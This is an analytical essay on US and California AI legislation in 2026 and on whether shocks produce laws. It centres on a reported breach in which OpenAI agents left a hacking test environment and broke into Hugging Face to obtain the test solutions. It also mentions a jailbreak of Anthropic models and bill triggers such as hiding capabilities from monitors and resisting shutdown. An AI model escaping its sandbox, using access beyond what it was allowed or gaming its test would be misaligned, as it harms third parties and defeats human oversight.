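Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia weakened that argument on 30 November, when it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can report a processor's location. Software that a company designs for itself may still be easier to build than whatever system the Commerce Department requires, and smugglers could try to disable either.

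Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, makes a broader case against the provisions in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. He wants Congress to pass the defence bill without them and cites its treatment of satellites in 1998, which is a close parallel. American satellite companies had come under investigation over whether they had helped China improve its rockets after a failed launch in 1996. Congress used the defence bill to move commercial satellites onto the list of weapons exports, which put them under much stricter rules. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites with no American parts, and American companies lost part of the world market, though researchers disagree about how much of the loss the rules caused.

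Unlike satellite buyers, who could turn to Europe, China had few other suppliers of comparable AI chips in 2026. That difference may shrink as Chinese manufacturers improve. The satellite rules had no expiry date, and Congress did not let the president relax them until the defence act for 2013, more than 14 years later.

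## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the bills that followed

Three months before the Nvidia allegations, Congress had to respond to a breach by AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its agents' hacking ability when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained the solutions to the test. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and called it unprecedented.

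Members of Congress introduced bills within two days but had passed none of them by early December. Much of what they proposed was older than the breach. California enacted two AI safety laws in September, and both had been before its legislature since early 2025.

### What was on the table by June

Before the breach, the main argument in Washington about AI law was over preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Trump administration then looked for ways to restrain the states without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for one "minimally burdensome"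 national standard. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws, such as Colorado's.

Other bills covered dangerous models. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. Developers that released such a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill was stricter than most that followed the breach because it required testing before release.

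On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft was 269 pages long (thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). It would have written existing federal AI programmes into law and preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

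The government also showed in June that it could withdraw an AI model without a new law. After researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to cut off access to Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos. Those powers exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, and some members of Congress thought they were not well suited to this use.

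In *What Should Be Done*, a post that month in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a former White House adviser described the confusion this caused. President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up a testing programme that was supposed to be voluntary but, the adviser argued, had become in practice a licensing system with no published requirements. The government had also apparently asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few American companies. Officials did not seem to know what would satisfy them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the period.

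The June restriction therefore gave two groups a reason to want a law. One thought the government needed a clear power to shut down a dangerous model, and the other wanted to limit a power the government was already using.

### Two bills on 23 July

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced two separate bills that would let the federal government stop an AI system.

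Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical means to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The main terms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), are:

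- The bill covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year.
- Companies must report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- Fines reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.
- The department must issue its rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

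The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* lists the events that would let the government step in under the bill. They include an AI system killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. The government could also act if a system pursued a goal its developers did not intend, hid a capability from its monitors or resisted being shut down. A system could do any of these last three things without harming anyone, so the bill would let officials act before harm occurs.

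There are signs that the sponsors did not write such a detailed bill from scratch in two days. They cited the June restriction on Anthropic's models as well as the breach. The central idea dates back to at least 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Press coverage of the federal bill names its supporters but not its drafters, and does not establish when drafting began.

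The bill might not have applied to the breach. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and OpenAI had not released at least one of the two models involved. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents entered the computers of a company that had not agreed to take part. Even so, legislators writing in response to the breach would probably have made sure that the bill covered it. The exemption makes more sense if the legislators wrote most of the bill earlier, with released models such as Anthropic's in mind. Or they may have copied a common exemption in a hurry.

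Several advocacy groups supported the bill, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Vísir's *Vilja tryggja að hægt sé að óvirkja gervigreindina*, an Icelandic news report, also lists ControlAI and the AI Policy Network. The sponsors cited a poll in which 86 per cent of people favoured a compulsory off switch, though this is weak evidence of who they think should control it.

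Critics worried mainly that a shutdown power could become a political weapon, a concern reported by The Next Web. The Trump administration had already barred Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to let its Claude models be used for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected on other grounds in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), arguing that the agents had largely done what OpenAI directed them to do and that a government order was very unlikely to stop a cyberattack in time. He also expected companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety.

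Thierer's point about speed is a strong argument against using the shutdown order during a fast attack. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to keep their own off switch, which they could use without waiting for a federal order, or against using the order on a model that has already behaved dangerously and is still in use.

The other bill of 23 July was Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their June draft. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess these companies. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk",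 and companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties.

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest example among the federal responses of a bill prepared in advance. Its sponsors had published a much longer version seven weeks before the breach and had already heard objections to it. They also narrowed its preemption of state law. The new bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and set rules for organisations that use AI.

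The two bills gave similar powers to different departments. Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, while Obernolte and Trahan chose Commerce, which already had CAISI and had carried out the June restriction. Congress would have to choose between the departments before it could combine the bills.

### The September proposals

By September, legislators had heard of other cases in which AI systems escaped human control, including some at Anthropic. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence". In their summary, they defined it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or is capable enough to dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government.

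In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had already published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The Sanders–Casar proposal goes further by making the ban permanent. Its definition may be hard to apply, since a system can exceed people at some mental tasks and fail at others.

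On 9 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, citing the breach as their reason. The bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines on how organisations can find and control AI agents, including how to verify who built an agent, monitor what it does and decide whether it is staying within accepted uses. Of the bills that followed the breach, this one deals most directly with agents, but it would not create a power to shut anything down. Press accounts include neither an earlier version of the text nor the names of its drafters.

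Neither group of sponsors had formally introduced its bill by mid-September. The House had only the week of 14 September to act before it left for the midterm elections.

### A resignation and the Senate talks

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on social media that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His posts spread widely, and attention turned to a bill that three senators were already negotiating.

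The senators were Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that Coxon's warnings had "jolted" some legislators. Her sources considered the senators' bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 and expected them to introduce it within days. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft that the public had not seen.

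Accounts differ on how much the resignation contributed to the bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites Gold's article as evidence that the resignation largely motivated the bill. Gold's article supports a weaker claim, because it describes the bill as already in progress. WLRN calls the bill "revived", which also suggests earlier work. The resignation probably gave the senators a reason to hurry and a better chance of attracting votes, but the reports do not establish when the senators began work on the bill or whether the July breach had prompted them.

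Coxon's resignation was closer to one of Birkland's focusing events than to a slow trend, even though it involved no accident. Outside experts had issued similar warnings for years, but this one came from someone who had been helping to build the systems. A list of trigger events might therefore include resignations and leaks as well as accidents.

The resignation was also one of several events within a few days. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September. By then it was difficult to separate the effect of the resignation from that of industry leaders' calls for a slower pace.

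Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) gave the fullest account of the draft the senators were discussing. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a standard known as a duty of care, and could send government auditors to test their products. If the government wanted to block a model's release, the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their laws on some of the same risks.

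Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", though nearly everything a developer had to do would depend on it. Cruz's public description was narrower than the draft, mentioning only catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to those risks might not have covered agents that broke into another company's computers.

Advocates tried to influence the text before the senators settled it. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups set out minimum terms. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies, compulsory audits by independent organisations, and a federal law that left states free to go further. The last demand conflicted with the preemption in the senators' draft.

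The president was a larger obstacle. On 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also said that existing law gave the government enough tools. Reuters took this as an indication that he would not sign a bill with new rules. A day earlier, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had said that Congress should not rush AI legislation.

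By the end of the month the talks had stopped. Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a text, so any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. The report that the bill had stalled came less than three weeks after the report that it might appear within days.

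Some members chose to investigate instead of legislating. Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI's part in the breach and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. An inquiry doesn't need agreement between the two chambers or a presidential signature, and it can produce evidence for a later bill.

### How industry used the same weeks

OpenAI, whose agents caused the breach, soon asked for regulation. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) urged Congress to pass compulsory national safety rules before it adjourned, even if imperfect. OpenAI emailed the same message to congressional offices that day, according to LaCasse.

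Lehane wanted the rules to include independent assessment of the most capable models, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wanted companies to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models had breached without permission during development or testing. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this notice requirement clearly fits what happened to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's position in June suggests that this was a smaller change than NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described. The article called it a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation, but OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published around the same time as the Great American AI Act, had already asked for compulsory evaluations of the most capable models. OpenAI did not want CAISI to be able to approve or block a release, and it wanted federal law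 to preempt state rules on the same risks. In another June document, OpenAI also supported laws on advanced AI in California and New York and a similar measure in Illinois.

The company's attitude to state legislation changed more. Lehane endorsed four more California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them. NDTV reports that the company had lobbied against some. Lehane now argued that states could agree on common safeguards that Congress might later adopt nationwide. The September statement did not repeat the request for preemption, but it still recommended the June blueprint, which contained that request.

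OpenAI gave up little by endorsing these bills, because California's legislature had already passed all four and the company's support could influence only the governor's decision. Supporting a demanding bill while legislators could still weaken it would be better evidence that the company had changed.

Critics close to the White House argued that the large AI companies wanted rules that would protect their position and raise costs for smaller rivals. Lehane replied that the rules should apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models and should not restrict openly released models. That would spare small developers for now, though they could face the same costs if they caught up.

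Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said the breach proved that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret and that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI. His company's business depends on sharing models openly, so he already had reason to argue this before the breach. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, continued to press for one national rulebook. Its chief economist had estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions and that most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

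OpenAI also prepared for the election. Lehane's team had been collecting new and repackaged policy proposals since August, to release after the vote on 3 November. VandeHei and Allen (2026) published the plan in *Behind the Curtain* two days before the vote. It included "speed limits" for the most powerful systems and state legislation to give communities a say in how companies build data centres, which OpenAI wanted to rename "AI compute campuses". The company aimed the proposals at the lame-duck session and at people likely to run for president in 2028.

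OpenAI began publishing them on schedule. On 5 November it promised to limit its use of secrecy agreements with public officials and to pay for the electricity and energy infrastructure of data centres that it owns and runs. It released a set of proposed rules for data centre developers the same day, Gil reports in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*. Few outside groups could have prepared as much material in three months. Its task was also easier than preparing for an accident, because it knew the date in advance.

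### A voluntary accord and two California laws

The White House preferred voluntary arrangements to new legislation. In August it gave a handful of technology companies the outline of a security framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for them, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for them.

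On 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The accord, which no court can enforce, commits the companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump described this as companies policing themselves, the Associated Press reported.

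The Senate talks had already stalled before the accord, but the accord may have made them harder to restart. Legislators who opposed a new law could now point to an existing agreement that included outside audits. The advocates had already answered that argument in their letter of 16 September, in which they welcomed the companies' recent commitments but warned that a voluntary promise goes only as far as a company allows.

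California moved faster than Congress. By 10 September Newsom had signed two of the bills that OpenAI endorsed. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new advanced models. AB 1405 requires the agency to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling certain audits. Neither includes the shutdown requirement that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

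Both bills date from February 2025, 17 months before the breach. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, had backed SB 813 since its early stages. The breach may have made it easier for Newsom to sign the two bills, but legislators had already done most of the work on them. The laws will also take time to have any effect. As with the federal cyber reporting law of 2022, much depends on how quickly an agency carries out its instructions.

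Other state measures are less connected to the breach. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in the spring, although the technology association had asked for a veto. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker law while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the original in court. Earlier in 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He plans to reintroduce it in the next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

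### The midterms and the lame-duck session

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Democrats also gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, so states may legislate on AI faster than Congress.

The clearest effect on AI legislation so far concerns preemption. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. States could keep or adopt stricter rules, as advocates had asked in their September letter. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not yet released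 the full text.

Trahan had needed a Republican partner in a Republican House, and accepting preemption was part of getting one. After the election she no longer needed one to pass a bill there. But Fiefia's opposition to preemption shows that the issue does not divide strictly by party. In Washington on 1 December, he criticised the idea of a three-year limit on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

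Lieu also gained influence when House Democrats elected him caucus chairman, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. He wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and says he would reject any federal law that prevents states from setting higher standards.

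Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, will help lead a new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. More than two dozen members have joined. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, they plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. Standing contacts of this kind were missing in July, although a caucus has no power to demand evidence or send a bill to the floor.

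It is less clear which committee will lead. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but he lost the 1 December vote for Democratic leader to the incumbent, Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position.

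The new majority will still need Republican votes. In the Senate, Democrats will be four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The election therefore improved an AI safety bill's chances of passing the House more than its chances of becoming law.

It also changed the reasons for acting before January. Republicans who want to limit state laws will have less influence in the next Congress, so they have more reason to compromise during the lame-duck session. Many Democrats can expect a bill closer to their preferences if they wait. But bills that have not passed will lapse on 3 January, and Democrats cannot count on another accident to renew the pressure.

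The table shows where the bills stood in early December 2026. Published accounts do not identify an outside drafter for any of the federal bills. Gold's report that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the Senate draft comes closest.

| Measure | Evidence that it predates the breach | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Introduced in September 2025 | Not enacted |
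| Great American AI Act (Obernolte–Trahan) | Draft released on 4 June 2026 | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte–Trahan) | Grew out of the June draft | Trahan is rewriting it; broad preemption dropped from her version |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu–Moran) | Similar requirement in California's 2024 bill; origin of the text unknown | In a House committee |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders–Casar) | Similar public proposal in October 2025; origin of the text unknown | Announced on 3 September; not enacted |
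| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer–Lawler) | None reported | Announced on 9 September; not enacted |
| Senate safety bill (Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune) | In progress before the September resignation; link to the breach unclear | Talks stalled in September |
| White House accord | A voluntary framework existed in August; origin of the text unknown | Signed on 29 September; not enforceable |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Introduced in February 2025 | Enacted in September; main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |

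## How often shocks change the law, and whether preparation helps

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that followed the Hugging Face breach. Histories of policy windows tend to leave out cases like this because writers usually pick shocks that were followed by a law, which can make preparation look more useful than it is. Suppose there are 100 shocks, a bill is ready for 80 of them, and laws follow 20 of the 100. If 16 of those 20 laws had a bill ready beforehand, a historian who studied only the laws would find preparation behind 80 per cent of them. But laws would have followed 16 of the 80 prepared shocks and 4 of the 20 unprepared ones, which is one in five for both groups, so preparation would have made no difference.

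### Studies that count the failures

In *After Disaster*, Birkland used testimony at congressional hearings to compare how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected the agenda in Washington. Earthquakes gave an opening to an organised community of seismologists and engineers, who pressed for research and safer buildings. No comparable group worked on hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief. Major oil spills drew in environmental groups that wanted stricter rules. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power had been fighting for years, and Three Mile Island gave both sides more to argue about. In his 1998 article, Birkland concluded that most focusing events change which issues dominate the debate, but the effect depends on how the people who work on the subject are organised. His evidence mainly concerns attention, and many issues that get attention never lead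 to a law.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) came closer to measuring the effect on law in *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy*. They collected more than 20,000 gun bills and about 3,200 enacted gun laws from the 50 US states, covering 1989 to 2014. They compared changes in legislation in states that had just had a mass shooting with changes in other states in the same years. This method accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

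A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state over the next year by about 15 per cent. Per death, mass shootings had roughly 80 times as much effect on bills as other gun murders did, so legislators were not responding to the total harm. When Republicans controlled the legislature, a mass shooting roughly doubled the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions. There was no statistically significant effect on laws enacted under Democratic control, or on laws that tightened restrictions.

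Shootings may sometimes lead to stricter laws, despite the missing effect under Democrats. New York passed strict gun controls in January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 26 people at a school in neighbouring Connecticut. A comparison between states with and without shootings would miss that response, because it would count New York as a state without a shooting.

Research on natural disasters is no more encouraging. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues compared the disasters that 85 countries suffered between 2007 and 2011 with later changes in their disaster policies (*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, 2021). Neither the number of disasters nor the deaths and economic losses they caused had any general link to better policy. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent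 or severe disasters reported slightly less than the others. However, governments rated their own progress, and one that had just handled a disaster badly may have given itself a lower rating even while it was improving.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), matched 673 disasters with 3,604 protective measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Disasters had a limited effect overall. Large economic losses led cities to prepare for the same kind of disaster, but mainly in politically stable countries. Deaths had little effect, and older disasters had none. Places with more disasters took fewer measures against hazards they had not recently experienced. If governments respond to AI incidents in the same way, a cyberattack might lead them to improve cyber defences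 but do little about other dangers from the same models.

Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, reviewed Swiss flood regulations from 1848 to 2020 alongside the country's most severe floods. They looked only for fundamental changes in the aims of flood policy, not smaller reforms. They found that such a change required both a very large flood and a strong coalition that already wanted the change when the flood came. The coalition mattered more than how much attention the flood received from the press or parliament.

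The Swiss result supports building a coalition before a shock, but it is weaker evidence on whether having a finished bill helps. All of these studies concern hazards that governments have dealt with for generations, and a country with no AI law may have more room to change after its first serious incident than Switzerland has after another flood. Even so, the evidence favours starting with a low estimate of the chance that any one shock will produce a law, and raising it only if the people in power already want to act.

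### Shocks that loosen the rules

The result in Republican states is the opposite of what supporters of gun control expect from a mass shooting. Gun-control groups blamed easy access to weapons, while many Republican legislators argued that more armed citizens could have stopped the attacker. Those legislators had the votes to pass laws based on their own explanation. When opponents control the legislature, a shock is therefore a risk as well as an opportunity for advocates of restriction.

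A shock could also loosen the rules on AI. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many Americans feared what it implied about Soviet missiles. Congress responded within a year by creating NASA and spending heavily on science education, which sped up the competition. If a Chinese laboratory released a model well ahead of the best American ones, Congress might remove obstacles for American developers. Even the July breach, an accident at an American company, led the head of Hugging Face to call for broader access to AI.

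Better preparation might change which side benefits. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication, that gun-control groups had become better organised. He expected that, unlike earlier campaigners, they would be "ready to promote specific policies" whenever the issue returned to the news. Opponents had organised too, and more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

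Some later events fit Poliquin's expectation. Florida's Republican legislature tightened gun laws within a month of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, and a month after the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its first major gun-safety law in decades. But these are famous successes, and citing only successes is the mistake that the state study avoided. A proper test would repeat that study for the years after 2014 and compare how states with better- and worse-organised groups responded.

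### What followed ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release was sudden and public, and it showed millions of people what language models could do. Although it harmed nobody, it drew governments' attention much as a focusing event does, so it is a useful earlier test of whether AI policy can move quickly.

The European Union was already negotiating a bill when ChatGPT was released. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The member governments agreed on their position a week after ChatGPT's release, and it included a section on general-purpose AI, so the issue predated ChatGPT. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and in June 2023 it voted to add specific duties for the developers of foundation models, the large models that products such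 as ChatGPT run on.

France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models that autumn, and the dispute nearly stopped the bill from passing. The compromise of December 2023 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

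Without a bill already in progress, the Parliament would have had to persuade the Commission to propose one and then wait for the proposal. The United States had no comparable bill in progress. Senators held private forums on AI in 2023, but no comprehensive law followed. Joining a large bill has a drawback, however, according to *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) by Anton Leicht, who researches AI policy at the think tank KIRA. He argues that safety advocates mainly wanted the provisions on general-purpose models but had to help save the entire act, which tied them to allies and rules that industry and right-wing parties disliked.

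Governments could set up testing bodies without waiting for a legislature. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The British one grew out of a government taskforce, and the American one became part of the Commerce Department. Leicht considers them the main success of the period because they built expertise and met far less opposition than regulation did. He thinks advocates should have focused on building institutions, which could have advised governments when the dangers became clearer.

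Events since 2024 only partly support that advice. Britain's institute survived a change of government. In the United States, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the Biden administration's AI safety work on his first day back in office, and the American institute later became CAISI. Later officials could change the institute without asking Congress because no statute had created it. CAISI was reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, which suggests that an institution can do little when the administration it serves does not want to use it.

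California's SB 1047 was a standalone bill, and no accident prompted it. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses.

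Leicht concluded from the defeat that laws against future dangers easily become unpopular, because their burdens are immediate and nobody can see their benefits until later. Advocates also lost credibility when evidence suggested that current models posed less biological risk than some politicians had come to believe. Critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it after its sponsors made concessions, and Leicht expected them to be more effective the next time because they now knew one another and had their arguments ready.

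The next attempt went better than this implied. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and he signed two more AI safety laws a year later. None of the three contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement, so the opposition may still have limited what could pass. Leicht also accepts that his case for holding back is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first. Then advocates who waited for a better moment might not get one.

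### Leicht's case against relying on shocks

Leicht makes the strongest sceptical argument in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, accepting that AI may change the world quickly but doubting that a useful shock will come in time. Leicht compares the hope for a political awakening to France's Maginot Line. German rearmament had alarmed the French into fortifying their border, but in 1940 the German army went around the defences.

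He begins with the possibility that no moderate shock occurs. As developers improve their safeguards, amateurs may be unable to misuse a model, so the first visible attack could come from a skilled group and be very large. Near misses rarely make national news, and job losses may build up too gradually to cause alarm.

The July breach was a moderate shock, caused by OpenAI's own agents during a test. This argument largely overlooks that source, and safeguards against malicious customers were irrelevant to it. Leicht's point about job losses has held up better, since no single announcement about jobs had opened a policy window by December. But slow trends also reached politicians through the midterm elections, in which AI and data centres mattered to many voters.

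Leicht then argues that people may not realise AI was involved. A cyberattack planned with AI might look like the work of an unusually capable gang, and governments might tighten network security without considering the model. After a pandemic, it could take years to find out whether AI had helped someone make the pathogen, and by then the policy window would have closed. He therefore recommends investing in attribution so investigators can identify AI's role while legislators are still paying attention.

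Attribution was easy in July because OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. The breach therefore barely weakens this objection, since it provides little evidence of how quickly investigators could trace an attack by a criminal using a model on private computers, or by a developer that chose not to disclose it.

Leicht also worries that the shock could favour the wrong issue. A fake video that caused a stock market panic would probably lead to rules on fake videos, and after mass redundancies, unions and employers would replace the people who now advise on advanced AI. Chance also affects which events get noticed. He thinks the reaction to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was out of proportion to its technical importance.

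The events of autumn 2026 support him. The allegation of Chinese spying around Nvidia concerned one executive's personal life and a customer suspected of diverting chips, yet by early December it had brought three export-control bills closer to passing than any of the bills that followed the breach. This was a useful result for people who see chip controls as a safety measure, but the more effective of the two shocks had not favoured the bills on testing or incident reporting that others wanted.

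Finally, Leicht argues that the first major shock matters most, because politicians choose their positions then and are reluctant to change them later. Some research supports the idea that positions harden. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislative offices and examined AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Both parties were open to regulation at first, partly because neither owned the issue and academics seemed neutral. Advocates could also choose the most favourable setting for a proposal, for example by treating it as a question of insurance rather than civil rights. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and proposals became stricter.

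Jacobson and colleagues, though, describe a gradual process that no single event completed. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted took part, and the researchers examined only bills that passed, so they may have overestimated how cooperative the early years were. Neither ChatGPT nor the July breach settled everyone's position. In 2026, OpenAI endorsed state bills that it had previously declined to support, and Lori Trahan dropped broad preemption from her bill after the election. Trump's opposition to new rules changed much less, and he could veto them.

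Leicht still wants advocates to prepare, by forming alliances with unions, critics of AI bias and others who might become important after an unexpected shock. His own account of the AI Act suggests that such alliances may be hard to hold together, but they would make a group less dependent on guessing the right event.

### Whether to wait for a warning shot

Some safety campaigners object to waiting for a warning shot. They consider it callous to hope for an accident they are supposed to be trying to prevent, and they doubt that one would persuade people who did not already understand the danger. If an AI system controlling intensive-care equipment killed patients in several hospitals, for instance, early reports might blame power cuts or faulty software, and most people might lose interest before anyone found the real cause.

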